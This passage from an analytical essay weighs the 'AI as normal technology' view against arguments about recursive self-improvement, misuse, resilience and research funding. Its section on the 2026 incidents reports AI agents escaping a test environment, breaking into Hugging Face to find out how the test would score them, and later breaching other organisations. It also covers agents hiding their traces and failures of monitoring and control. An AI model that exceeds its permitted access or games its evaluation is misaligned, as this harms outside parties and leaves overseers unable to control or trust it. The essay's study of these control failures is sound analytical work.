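The study's index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so Anthropic's models may have improved less at everything else. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. But METR thinks it could be underestimating the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports disagreement within METR's team.

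A new technique can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. But reasoning models had already appeared during METR's baseline period, which weakens them as an explanation of METR's result. Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. METR's finding on compute is evidence against that as an explanation of the whole acceleration.

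The clearest test would compare the same researchers working with and without AI. The Decoder reports that METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. Until someone runs one, the 80 per cent figure remains a judgement by people who have seen the data.

Hardly anyone else can check that judgement, because Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to cut most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He says that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and help others go faster. He also says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that METR does not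 think AI can yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

That leaves a moderately strong case that Anthropic has sped up and a weaker one that AI is the main reason. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, goes further than her colleagues' report. Based on the report and Anthropic's safety policy, she thinks the company has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic has promised its own analysis of where it stands relative to that threshold.

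### Why the loop might still fade

*Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, published in September by the technology writer Ramez Naam, makes one of the best-known sceptical arguments. Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating. METR's study has since weakened that point, but his other points don't depend on it. As Noahpinion summarises them, OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before. Continued acceleration would therefore take exponentially more chips and money.

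Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion. That is a large shortfall, but the estimate is better evidence about 2026 than about 2028. By Anthropic's own ratings, the share of research that Claude leads grew more than 25-fold in six months. Even if those ratings are too high, a loop that depends on how much research AI does could strengthen quickly.

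The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at costs. They find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has become more expensive, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Nathan Lambert, who researches how to train language models, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is improving itself but that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential. One source of friction is people's limited ability to direct AI agents. A researcher gains a lot from managing three or four, but only some people could make good use of 30 or 40, and very few could think of 300 useful tasks a day.

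An AI manager could hand out the tasks instead, but Lambert expects it to run into the same problem before long, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. In a related piece for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell argues that limits on how much work can happen in parallel could delay an explosion even after AI has automated research.

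Lambert also points to politics inside the companies. The improvements that AI makes today use less than about a million dollars of computing a day, and he doubts that executives would let AI systems spend billions without people deciding how to spend the money. That is plausible for cautious executives, but those who believed a rival was about to pull ahead might decide differently.

An AI can keep adjusting a training method until one score improves. According to Lambert, the best researchers have the harder task of making many ideas work together without making anything else worse. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. During his doctorate, people had high hopes for software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

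Cunningham and colleagues build the same concern into their model by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI systems might keep improving on AI research benchmarks without improving much at other valuable work. Such a gap can be large. According to one entry in METR's *Notes*, about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a well-known software benchmark were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

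Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A check on one of the papers with an OpenAI model had a similar result. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and the companies now have stronger models. But these agents failed at judgement rather than coding, and Anthropic also says judgement is where Claude is weakest.

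The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this weakness will disappear as it did in mathematics. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that by 2026 one had solved one of the field's most famous open problems. He thinks AI research is like mathematics in that people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He also calculates that an automated researcher working ten times as fast as a person, without stopping, would do about 50 times as much in a week.

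Patel and Lambert disagree mainly about how much AI research can be checked quickly and at low cost. A computer can verify a proof in minutes. It can also measure whether a training program runs faster, and Claude already far outperforms people at speeding up such programs. But finding out whether a new training method will make next year's model more useful may take months and a great deal of money, so an AI cannot practice on thousands of such problems.

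Slow adoption could still leave automated AI research short of chips, because customers pay for part of a laboratory's computing. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining that he can't buy a trillion dollars of computing for 2027 because the company would go bankrupt if revenue arrived a year later than he expects.

The need for revenue is a good argument against an intelligence explosion that takes ten years, but a weaker one against an explosion that takes two, because investors have been willing to pay for chips well before the revenue arrives. Customers can also provide revenue without reorganising their work. A law firm that pays for chatbots but changes nothing else still helps to fund the next model.

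### Narayanan's position in 2026

Narayanan addressed recursive self-improvement in a July keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, which he published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He called the framework correct and useful unless and until some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes future impacts very different from past ones. He takes that possibility seriously but is "not particularly losing sleep over it".

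This is a clearer exception than he and Kapoor made before. In 2025 they denied that recursive self-improvement was central to the dispute, and he still holds part of that view. He argued in the keynote that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations would take decades to adapt. He said this adaptation had not really begun even in software engineering.

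Someone can consistently hold that an explosion would change the forecast and that jobs would not vanish overnight. But then the slow pace of reorganisation is only a reason to expect employment to change gradually. To estimate how likely an explosion is, Narayanan needs evidence about AI research itself.

He addressed that question in a September note, distinguishing between delegating tasks to AI and making faster progress. The distinction is sound, and it undercuts much of what the companies publish. Anthropic's 26 per cent and OpenAI's research intern both concern delegation. If AI takes over the coding and researchers then spend their days waiting for experiments, delegation can rise steeply while the pace of progress stays much the same.

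METR's study tried to measure progress directly, so the distinction alone does not rebut it. A critic can still object that the index covers only well-specified tasks, or that the evidence for AI's share of the acceleration is mostly secret. These objections are reasons to doubt the size of the effect, but not to expect no effect at all. Slow adoption by the rest of the economy has no bearing on either objection.

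Narayanan also names fully closed-loop research, in which AI systems improve AI without human involvement, as a target for regulation. He therefore accepts that governments may need rules for something that could happen inside one company before anyone else has adopted it. A regulator would have to decide how much human judgement is enough to keep research from counting as closed-loop. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code while people choose the problems, and a company could have one person approve every experiment without giving that person time to understand any of them. The regulator would also need access to internal records to tell whether people at the company were still exercising that judgement.

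## 2026: harm without wide adoption, and the case for resilience

A few people could cause large effects through closed-loop research or deliberate misuse before the rest of the economy adopts AI. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor publicly disagreed with the journalist Derek Thompson about misuse.

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised *AI as Normal Technology* and found that its account of the economy fitted much of the evidence. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and radiologists' employment and pay were still rising. But if the essay was wrong, he wrote, the first country whose AI could improve itself might gain a lasting advantage, and AI, unlike cars, might develop dangerous abilities that nobody had planned.

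Narayanan and Kapoor answered later that month in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They said that Thompson, like many other readers, accepted their economics but rejected their view of safety. They repeated that the two rest on different arguments. Their view of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society can build up its defences. They added that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. For example, a criminal who wants AI to help break into a hospital's network needs one working copy and doesn't need an organisation to approve its use.

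Their claim that the arguments were always separate is mostly fair. The original essay discusses misuse, and that discussion depends very little on diffusion. But they also wrote in the essay that risks arise mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". A reader could easily have concluded that slow adoption would delay the harms along with the benefits.

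### Attack and defence instead of diffusion

The critics no longer rely on step 2 of the diffusion objection when it comes to misuse. The share of American working hours that AI assists with, whether 6 per cent or 60, does not show what a small group of attackers could do with it. The post *AI is not normal technology* makes a similar distinction. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but considers biological attack the most concrete catastrophic risk.

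Attackers won't necessarily win. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that hunt for flaws in other software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Yet they became mainly a defensive tool, because defenders paid for much of their development and have better access to the systems they need to test. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that during this change, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

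Past experience with fuzzers is limited evidence about AI agents. A fuzzer finds a flaw and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, whereas an agent may also be able to carry out the rest of the attack.

In the original essay, the authors argue that defences should sit "downstream" of the model, at the places where an attack does its damage. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. Email filters and browser warnings can stop the message whoever wrote it, and they already work against human criminals. The argument is strong for phishing, where one successful email rarely causes a catastrophe, but weaker for an engineered disease, where the defences might have to work every time.

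### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. Hundreds of agents were involved, and they were looking for information about how the test would score them.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* dates the escape to between 11 and 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions, the earliest from 9 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, though Dubach warns that this doesn't prove the agents were unable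 to make one.

Marcus notes in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents detected the break-in. Marcus is a well-known sceptic of language models' abilities, but he thought people were right to be concerned. OpenAI reportedly learned what had happened only when Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and confirmed its part five days later.

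On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Australia's Medicare portal was also among the systems that companies' agents accessed without authorisation that summer. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more instances of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

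The damage that companies have disclosed is small, but the incidents are direct evidence that a system can harm outsiders before its public release, when no hospital or law firm has adopted it. One of the models in the Hugging Face case was an internal prototype, and Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI's timeline dates a training run for an experimental, unreleased model to 7 May. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, said that companies had run tests like OpenAI's for years, but that models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

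The incidents also support the earlier worry about secrecy. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch argues that the public was lucky to hear of the attack, partly because the victim spoke first, and wants companies to be very open about what their internal models can do.

These were accidents, though, and Thompson was mainly worried about people who intend harm. The closest case to that comes from a personal blog, which is a weak source. *Rogue AI* (Furze, 2026) mentions a government in the Asia-Pacific region that lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. If the account is accurate, attackers can already do some damage with agents that anyone can obtain. Silicon Prairies' *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, warning that malicious people will soon deploy such swarms deliberately, with advantages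 that OpenAI's agents lacked.

We can learn very little about an intelligence explosion from this. The agents were trying to do well in a test, not designing better successors, and a talent for breaking into computers doesn't show that the returns to AI research are above 1. Schneier (2026), in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, says that the trends he sees in AI hacking don't depend on any major breakthrough. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical article in Breakthrough Journal, sees little sign that the agents acted of their own volition, but adds that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. Someone who is certain that no explosion will happen therefore still has to worry about this kind of harm.

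Rapid progress in hacking makes rapid progress in the more checkable parts of AI research somewhat more plausible, because both kinds of work are digital and an agent can often see at once whether an attempt succeeded. The connection is indirect, and it provides no evidence about whether AI can choose research problems well.

### What the critics changed their minds about

In September, the critics responded to the incidents with AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, in which they admitted three mistakes. They had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, so the speed of progress in hacking surprised them.

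The admission about development and testing matters most for the diffusion objection. Step 1 is that harms come from use, and in 2025 the critics thought most of the important uses came after release. They now accept that a company's private tests are important uses too.

But they think much of their view survived. They had expected dangerous behaviour to appear gradually, with time to react, and they point out that these agents attracted wide attention while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. This is reasonable, but the evidence is biased because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, which would leave out an agent that hid its traces well. Anthropic's tests going back to April, which it disclosed only at the end of July, suggest that discovery can take months.

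The critics also interpret the incidents mainly as failures of control, by which they mean safeguards outside the model, such as isolation and monitoring. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If so, a new theory of machine motives is not the most urgent need. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, similarly warns that self-serving hype about rogue AI leads regulators to the wrong fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor add, however, that control remains unsolved, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if companies invest much more in it. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how AI companies organise themselves as a way to "pace the frontier".

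Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, argues that the law would need three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. No change in the law would remove all of liability's limits, because after a large enough catastrophe the company responsible might have far too little money to pay for the damage.

### Resilience or nonproliferation

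Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of resilience include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and payments to people who find and report security flaws. They believe most such measures would help whatever happens with AI.

They say that releasing models openly, encouraging competition and spreading authority among many regulators would strengthen society if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend these measures, cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course. Changing course may be difficult, because nobody can take back an openly released model.

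Nonproliferation might make things worse. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, many products will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could expose them all. The authors recall the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread so well because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would be able to study the models, and defenders would lose tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. These harms may be acceptable for the sake of keeping a superintelligence in few hands, but if none is coming, society suffers them for nothing and also ends up with more concentrated power, which the authors consider one of the main dangers of normal AI.

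Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face was attacked, it could not use leading models from OpenAI or Anthropic against the attackers and had to use Chinese ones. More than 40 companies and other organisations then formed an alliance to share open defensive tools. The episode is good evidence that badly designed restrictions hurt defenders, but weaker evidence against restrictions in general, because an AI company could approve trusted defenders in advance. However, a small firm attacked at the weekend might not be on the approved list.

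Nuclear nonproliferation has required treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It has had some success because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent for AI. The main techniques are public, and the two estimate that models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, adds that a given level of AI capability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrank every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land. If building a model able to help with a biological weapon cost a billion dollars today and the cost fell by two-thirds each year, it would cost about $1.4 million after six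 years, and thousands of organisations could afford it.

This is a convincing argument against relying on nonproliferation to stop terrorists, because they need only a fixed level of capability. It applies less well to an intelligence explosion, where the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead. The most advanced AI research needs enormous numbers of chips, and a government can find a large data centre much more easily than a copied file. So a policy might still limit what the leading company does with its future models, even if it fails to keep older ones from criminals.

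**What makes an intervention extraordinary.** Thompson wrote of "extraordinary regulations" without defining them closely, so Narayanan and Kapoor proposed three marks:

- The government restricts an activity because of harm that it expects, before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
- The restriction falls on people who are not directly responsible, such as the maker of a tool that a criminal misuses.
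- The government bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration.

They treat these as matters of degree, so a measure that has more of them should have a stronger justification. They rate voluntary testing before release as fairly mild, export controls on chips as modest, and licences for new models and bans on open ones as much more extreme. They fear that governments would slide from the mild measures to the extreme ones, and ask supporters where they would stop. The United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later withdrew those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

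If a legislature required AI companies to isolate and monitor their own agents during dangerous tests, the law would count as ordinary regulation by the critics' own three marks. The harm is no longer hypothetical after the summer of 2026, the duty would fall on the company that runs the agents, and the law would have gone through the normal process. This is true even though the law would reach inside a laboratory and cover models that nobody outside has used. A limit on how fast capabilities may rise, which Chan and colleagues want governments to consider, would need a stronger justification, because nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion do any harm.

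### Defences also have to spread

The critics' own account of diffusion raises a problem for resilience. Filters, software fixes and staff training protect people only once organisations adopt them, so attackers can gain from the delay if adoption is slow.

Software patching is a good test. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, the supplier publishes a fix, and each organisation that runs the program has to install it. In October 2026, a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, leaked one day before the fix was ready. In *AI #191*, Mowshowitz called it probably the worst day in the history of cybersecurity and expected that many small sites would never recover. That was one commentator's early judgement, and the leak made matters unusually bad, but small sites often have nobody responsible for updates.

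To see why speed matters, suppose a million websites have the same flaw, and each week half of those still exposed install the fix.

| When attackers start using the flaw | Sites still exposed |
|---|---|
| One day after the fix | about 906,000 |
| 30 days after | about 51,000 |
| 13 weeks after | about 120 |

If AI lets attackers start after a day instead of a month, they find almost 18 times as many open targets, even though the defenders are as fast as before. The calculation also assumes that every owner updates eventually. If 5 per cent never do, 50,000 sites stay exposed permanently.

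Defenders can't simply install fixes faster, because rushing can cause failures too. In November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reported another rise in cyber incidents, most of which came with assurances that no attack had taken place. Some organisations said that rushing to install fixes had crashed their systems. Mowshowitz plainly doubted the assurances, but this explanation is believable. A hospital tests updates before installing them because a failed update can shut down equipment that patients need. The same caution protects patients from bad AI products, but it also leaves old flaws unfixed for longer.

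Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and they concede that resilience requires action by far more people than nonproliferation does. They also describe the American government as poor at the work this takes, including passing laws, funding defences and coordinating agencies. Their forecast that institutions will take decades to adapt to AI is therefore in some tension with their hope that the same institutions will build defences in time.

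The tension is smaller for defences that need few adopters. A browser maker can send a fix to hundreds of millions of people overnight, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders without their customers changing anything. Attackers have bottlenecks too. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most cybercriminals are held back less by the difficulty of breaking in than by the difficulty of making money from it. That second obstacle doesn't apply to a government or a vandal that only wants to cause damage.

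This affects how much a delay helps. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls access limits, export controls and pauses "all futile", because American companies are only a few months ahead. But in the table, a 13-week delay reduces the number of exposed sites from a million to about 120, provided that defenders use the time to find the flaws and publish fixes. Narayanan and Kapoor are more moderate. They agree that testing before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

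The same delay helps the slowest organisations much less. If hospitals with old equipment took a year to halve the number of exposed machines, 84 per cent of them would still be exposed after three months. These hospitals would gain more from money and staff to replace the equipment than from a few extra months of restricted access.

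## From slow adoption to research priorities: whether the conclusion follows

Step 4 of the diffusion objection concerns choices between uses of the same money. For example, a foundation that buys new equipment for a hospital cannot spend that money on studying an intelligence explosion. Someone who accepts that AI will change most of the economy slowly still needs a reason to think that the equipment, or research on how hospitals adopt AI, is a better use of the money.

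### The case for studying something else

The critics' case starts from the scarcity of people who can both understand a frontier AI model and draft a workable law. If these people spend three years designing treaties for superintelligence, they cannot use that time to help courts or hospitals. Thorstad made a similar complaint about donations that moved away from global health.

Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that unless researchers get much better at measuring the present, "the level of energy directed at prediction will be misdirected", because nobody will be able to settle who was right. They doubt that people would agree on whether AGI had arrived even after someone had built it. They also point to a poor record of predicting social effects. By their account, AI has not become the powerful tool for manipulating elections that many people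 expected, and most observers were surprised by AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage.

But AI advances can also come earlier than expected. In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team jointly predicted that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science by itself in early 2029. About a year later, according to Patel in Noahpinion, a model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The prediction has not clearly failed, since a proof is not a laboratory discovery, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did. If forecasts are this unreliable, planning only for what seems foreseeable is risky too.

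The argument from futility is also stronger against detailed scenarios than against general questions. A researcher can work out how an inspector might verify a limit on training runs without knowing which company would start an intelligence explosion, or when. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which includes a scenario where the economy grows by 50 per cent in 2032 and then doubles every year on average until 2037. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* calls the economics absurd, but says people should think hard now about what superintelligence could do to the economy and national security.

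Narayanan and Kapoor do name other questions that they want people to study. Some come from their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and others from the list of essays that Narayanan and Kapoor have published since:

- How do criminals and other attackers actually use AI? The two find strikingly little research on this. The main database of AI incidents relies on news reports, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover.
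- How far does adoption lag behind invention in each field, and why?
- Will AI make legal services cheaper for clients?
- Could AI slow science down, even if scientists produce more?
- How can testers measure whether an agent is reliable, as well as whether it is capable?

"AI as Normal Technology" says that if AI is a normal technology, job losses in particular occupations, inequality and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophic risks.

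Work of this kind can have results quickly. In 2016, the US aviation regulator set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. A study of what keeps a useful AI tool out of courtrooms might help within a few years, and the researchers would soon find out whether they were right. Researchers who prepare for an intelligence explosion may wait decades to find out, if they ever do.

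The prospect of quick benefits also gives other people a reason to fund the work. A company that sells diagnostic software already wants to know why hospitals won't buy it. Nobody profits in the same way from learning how attackers use AI, so the critics have a much better argument for funding research on that question than for funding studies of adoption in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they propose more funding for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that, at major AI conferences, papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It estimates that Microsoft alone had over 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness, while all companies combined had perhaps 125 working on alignment or extinction risks.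 The estimate of 125 relies on a projection from 2022.

These counts are evidence against the claim that the critics' concerns in general get too little attention, but they don't cover the choice in step 4. They include papers on biased image recognition, which don't explain why courts adopt AI slowly, and papers on alignment, which aren't governance research on an intelligence explosion. To show that effort is going to the wrong place, someone would have to count the people working on slow adoption and those working on the governance of an intelligence explosion.

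### Preparing before the danger is certain

The AI Futures Project expects transformative AI fairly soon, but it argues that early preparation makes sense even on the critics' assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor have never given a number, but the project guesses from their comparison with the early Industrial Revolution that they expect AI to take 50 to 100 years to outgrow the world described in Part II. Its researchers accept that distant dangers are harder to foresee and prevent, but they still think a few basic steps are worthwhile if the danger will arrive within our children's lifetimes.

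How early to start depends on how long the preparation takes and how much warning people will get. Suppose a treaty takes eight years to negotiate and the first clear sign of an explosion comes two years before it happens. Negotiators would then have to begin six years before the sign. Slow institutions lengthen the preparation, so a critic who stresses how slowly governments adapt gives defenders of the research a reason to start early. But if the explosion is fifty years away, an eight-year task can wait.

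The AI Futures Project supports its case with examples of people who acted too late. They resemble an intelligence explosion to very different degrees.

On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over COVID-19. "Growthers" extrapolated the rising case numbers, while "base-raters" thought that the world rarely changes so fast and that very bad outcomes were unlikely, even if they couldn't say exactly why. The AI Futures Project thinks people who set aside an intelligence explosion as too speculative are repeating the base-raters' mistake.

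With both COVID-19 and an intelligence explosion, people have to decide whether a trend will continue under conditions they haven't yet seen. But by March 2020 the virus was already killing people, doctors could count cases, and people knew from earlier pandemics how bad one could be. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up makes the two cases a little more alike, although we can't tell from it whether the acceleration will continue. COVID-19 is therefore a better argument for watching AI companies closely and reacting early than for preparing decades ahead.

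The virus example was also chosen with hindsight. The AI Futures Project mentions the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910, when the people who expected nothing unusual were right. It replies that it is only asking people not to treat great uncertainty as proof of safety. That principle is sound whether or not AI resembles a virus.

Preparing for an intelligence explosion is like responding to climate change in that both can take a long time. A full return to nuclear power could take decades, and the AI Futures Project wishes governments had started long ago. But those governments knew how to build a nuclear power station and what it would replace. People who prepare for an intelligence explosion often don't know which measures would work, so they have more reason to begin with research and less reason to commit to one expensive plan.

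Some bacteria now resist almost every antibiotic, partly because doctors prescribed the drugs too freely for decades. This shows that some damage is very hard to undo. But the resistance built up slowly through millions of ordinary prescriptions, so it is more like the harms that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about than like a sudden danger from one laboratory. This example is a good reason to study how people adopt a technology while they are still adopting it.

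The AI Futures Project's other examples, American government debt and expensive city housing, support its case least. Voters and politicians broadly knew that borrowing adds to debt and that too little building raises prices. They needed the will to act much more than further research.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion. A funder can pay for explosion research, which helps only if the explosion happens, or for adoption research, which helps only if it doesn't.

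Suppose an explosion happens in 10 out of 100 equally likely futures. If adoption research does one unit of good in each of the other 90, explosion research must do 9 units in each of the 10 to match the total of 90. In general, if the chance of an explosion is *p*, explosion research must do (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much good in a future with an explosion as adoption research does in a future without one.

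The table shows this multiple for three values of *p*, along with two variations on the example:

| Chance of an explosion | Each kind of research helps in only one case | Adoption research helps equally in both cases | Explosion research is also half as useful as adoption research if there is no explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 times | 50 times | 24.5 times |
| 10% | 9 times | 10 times | 4.5 times |
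| 30% | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 1.2 times |

Explosion research has to be only a little over twice as valuable at 30 per cent, but 49 times as valuable at 2 per cent. It might still be that valuable if it could prevent a catastrophe. But even an excellent draft treaty can't do that if no government reads it, so the funder also has to estimate how likely anyone is to use the research.

The last column covers research that remains useful if the explosion never happens. A good method for auditing unreleased models, for instance, would also help prevent accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Funders who doubt the premise can therefore ask for such projects instead of abandoning the subject.

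In this calculation, slow adoption mainly changes how much good each kind of research does. It changes *p* much less, because an explosion could begin inside one company. If hospitals and courts will take decades to adopt AI, research that shortens the delay becomes more valuable. If its value doubled, the 9 in the table would become 18. Slow adoption also makes explosion research less valuable where a danger depends on wide adoption, but not where a few people could cause the harm. So slow adoption can change which research a funder should prefer, but the funder also needs estimates of the other quantities to decide.

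The example also treats the choice as all or nothing. The first few people to study a neglected question usually learn more than the thousandth person to join a crowded field, so it may well be best to fund some of each.

### The critics' objection to such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows whether to use 2, 10 or 30 per cent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability and find that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI:

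- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate your risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. There are no records of similar events for extinction by AI.
- **A reliable model.** Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often small ones hit and how size relates to frequency. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and loss of control.
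- **Personal judgement.** Forecasters can simply give their best guess, but the guesses differ enormously.

Their main evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, in which participants tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a proven record on other questions, said 0.38 per cent. These are estimates of extinction, not of an intelligence explosion. But if estimates of an explosion ranged from 12 down to 0.38 per cent, the multiple in the table's first column would range from about 7 to about 260.

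A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show whom to trust about very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 per cent. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which was better.

Averaging many opinions doesn't remove a bias that people share. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports a survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 to 10 per cent. People may choose to work on AI because they already believe that it will change the world, which would push such estimates up.

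Individual estimates can be even less solid. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, about a senator who cited Geoffrey Hinton in calling for action, gives Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. Garton Ash's *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026) reports that Hinton told an interviewer 50 per cent, "because I haven't got a clue how to estimate the real number".

This is a convincing case against treating any single figure as a measurement. It is a weaker argument about research priorities, because Narayanan and Kapoor limit it to public policy. They say that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could accept, and that an expert's hunch is not enough. They don't object to forecasting extinction risks as academic work, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A foundation choosing between two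 research grants is a private decision maker, and a grant doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

A foundation that spends nothing on explosion research is acting as though the chance of an explosion is too small, or the research too weak, to matter. It needs reasons for that judgement even if it never puts a number on the chance. Instead of avoiding numbers, it could test its choice against a range of percentages, as in the table, and prefer projects that look reasonable across most of the range.

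Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the earth in 2032. More observations then settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear war is different, because no observation today can remove the uncertainty about what leaders will do.

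The AI Futures Project replies that the distinction is not this sharp. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 below 16 per cent, and another quarter put it above 40 per cent. The project adds that claims about AI and social trust, which the critics take seriously, are just as speculative.

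Even if the distinction holds, it supports more research. Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of a speculative risk gives a reason to delay drastic laws, but such a risk is still worth studying if more study could show that it is zero, just as it was worth pointing telescopes at YR4. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a major goal, and they recommend joint projects by researchers with opposing views.

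### The joint statement

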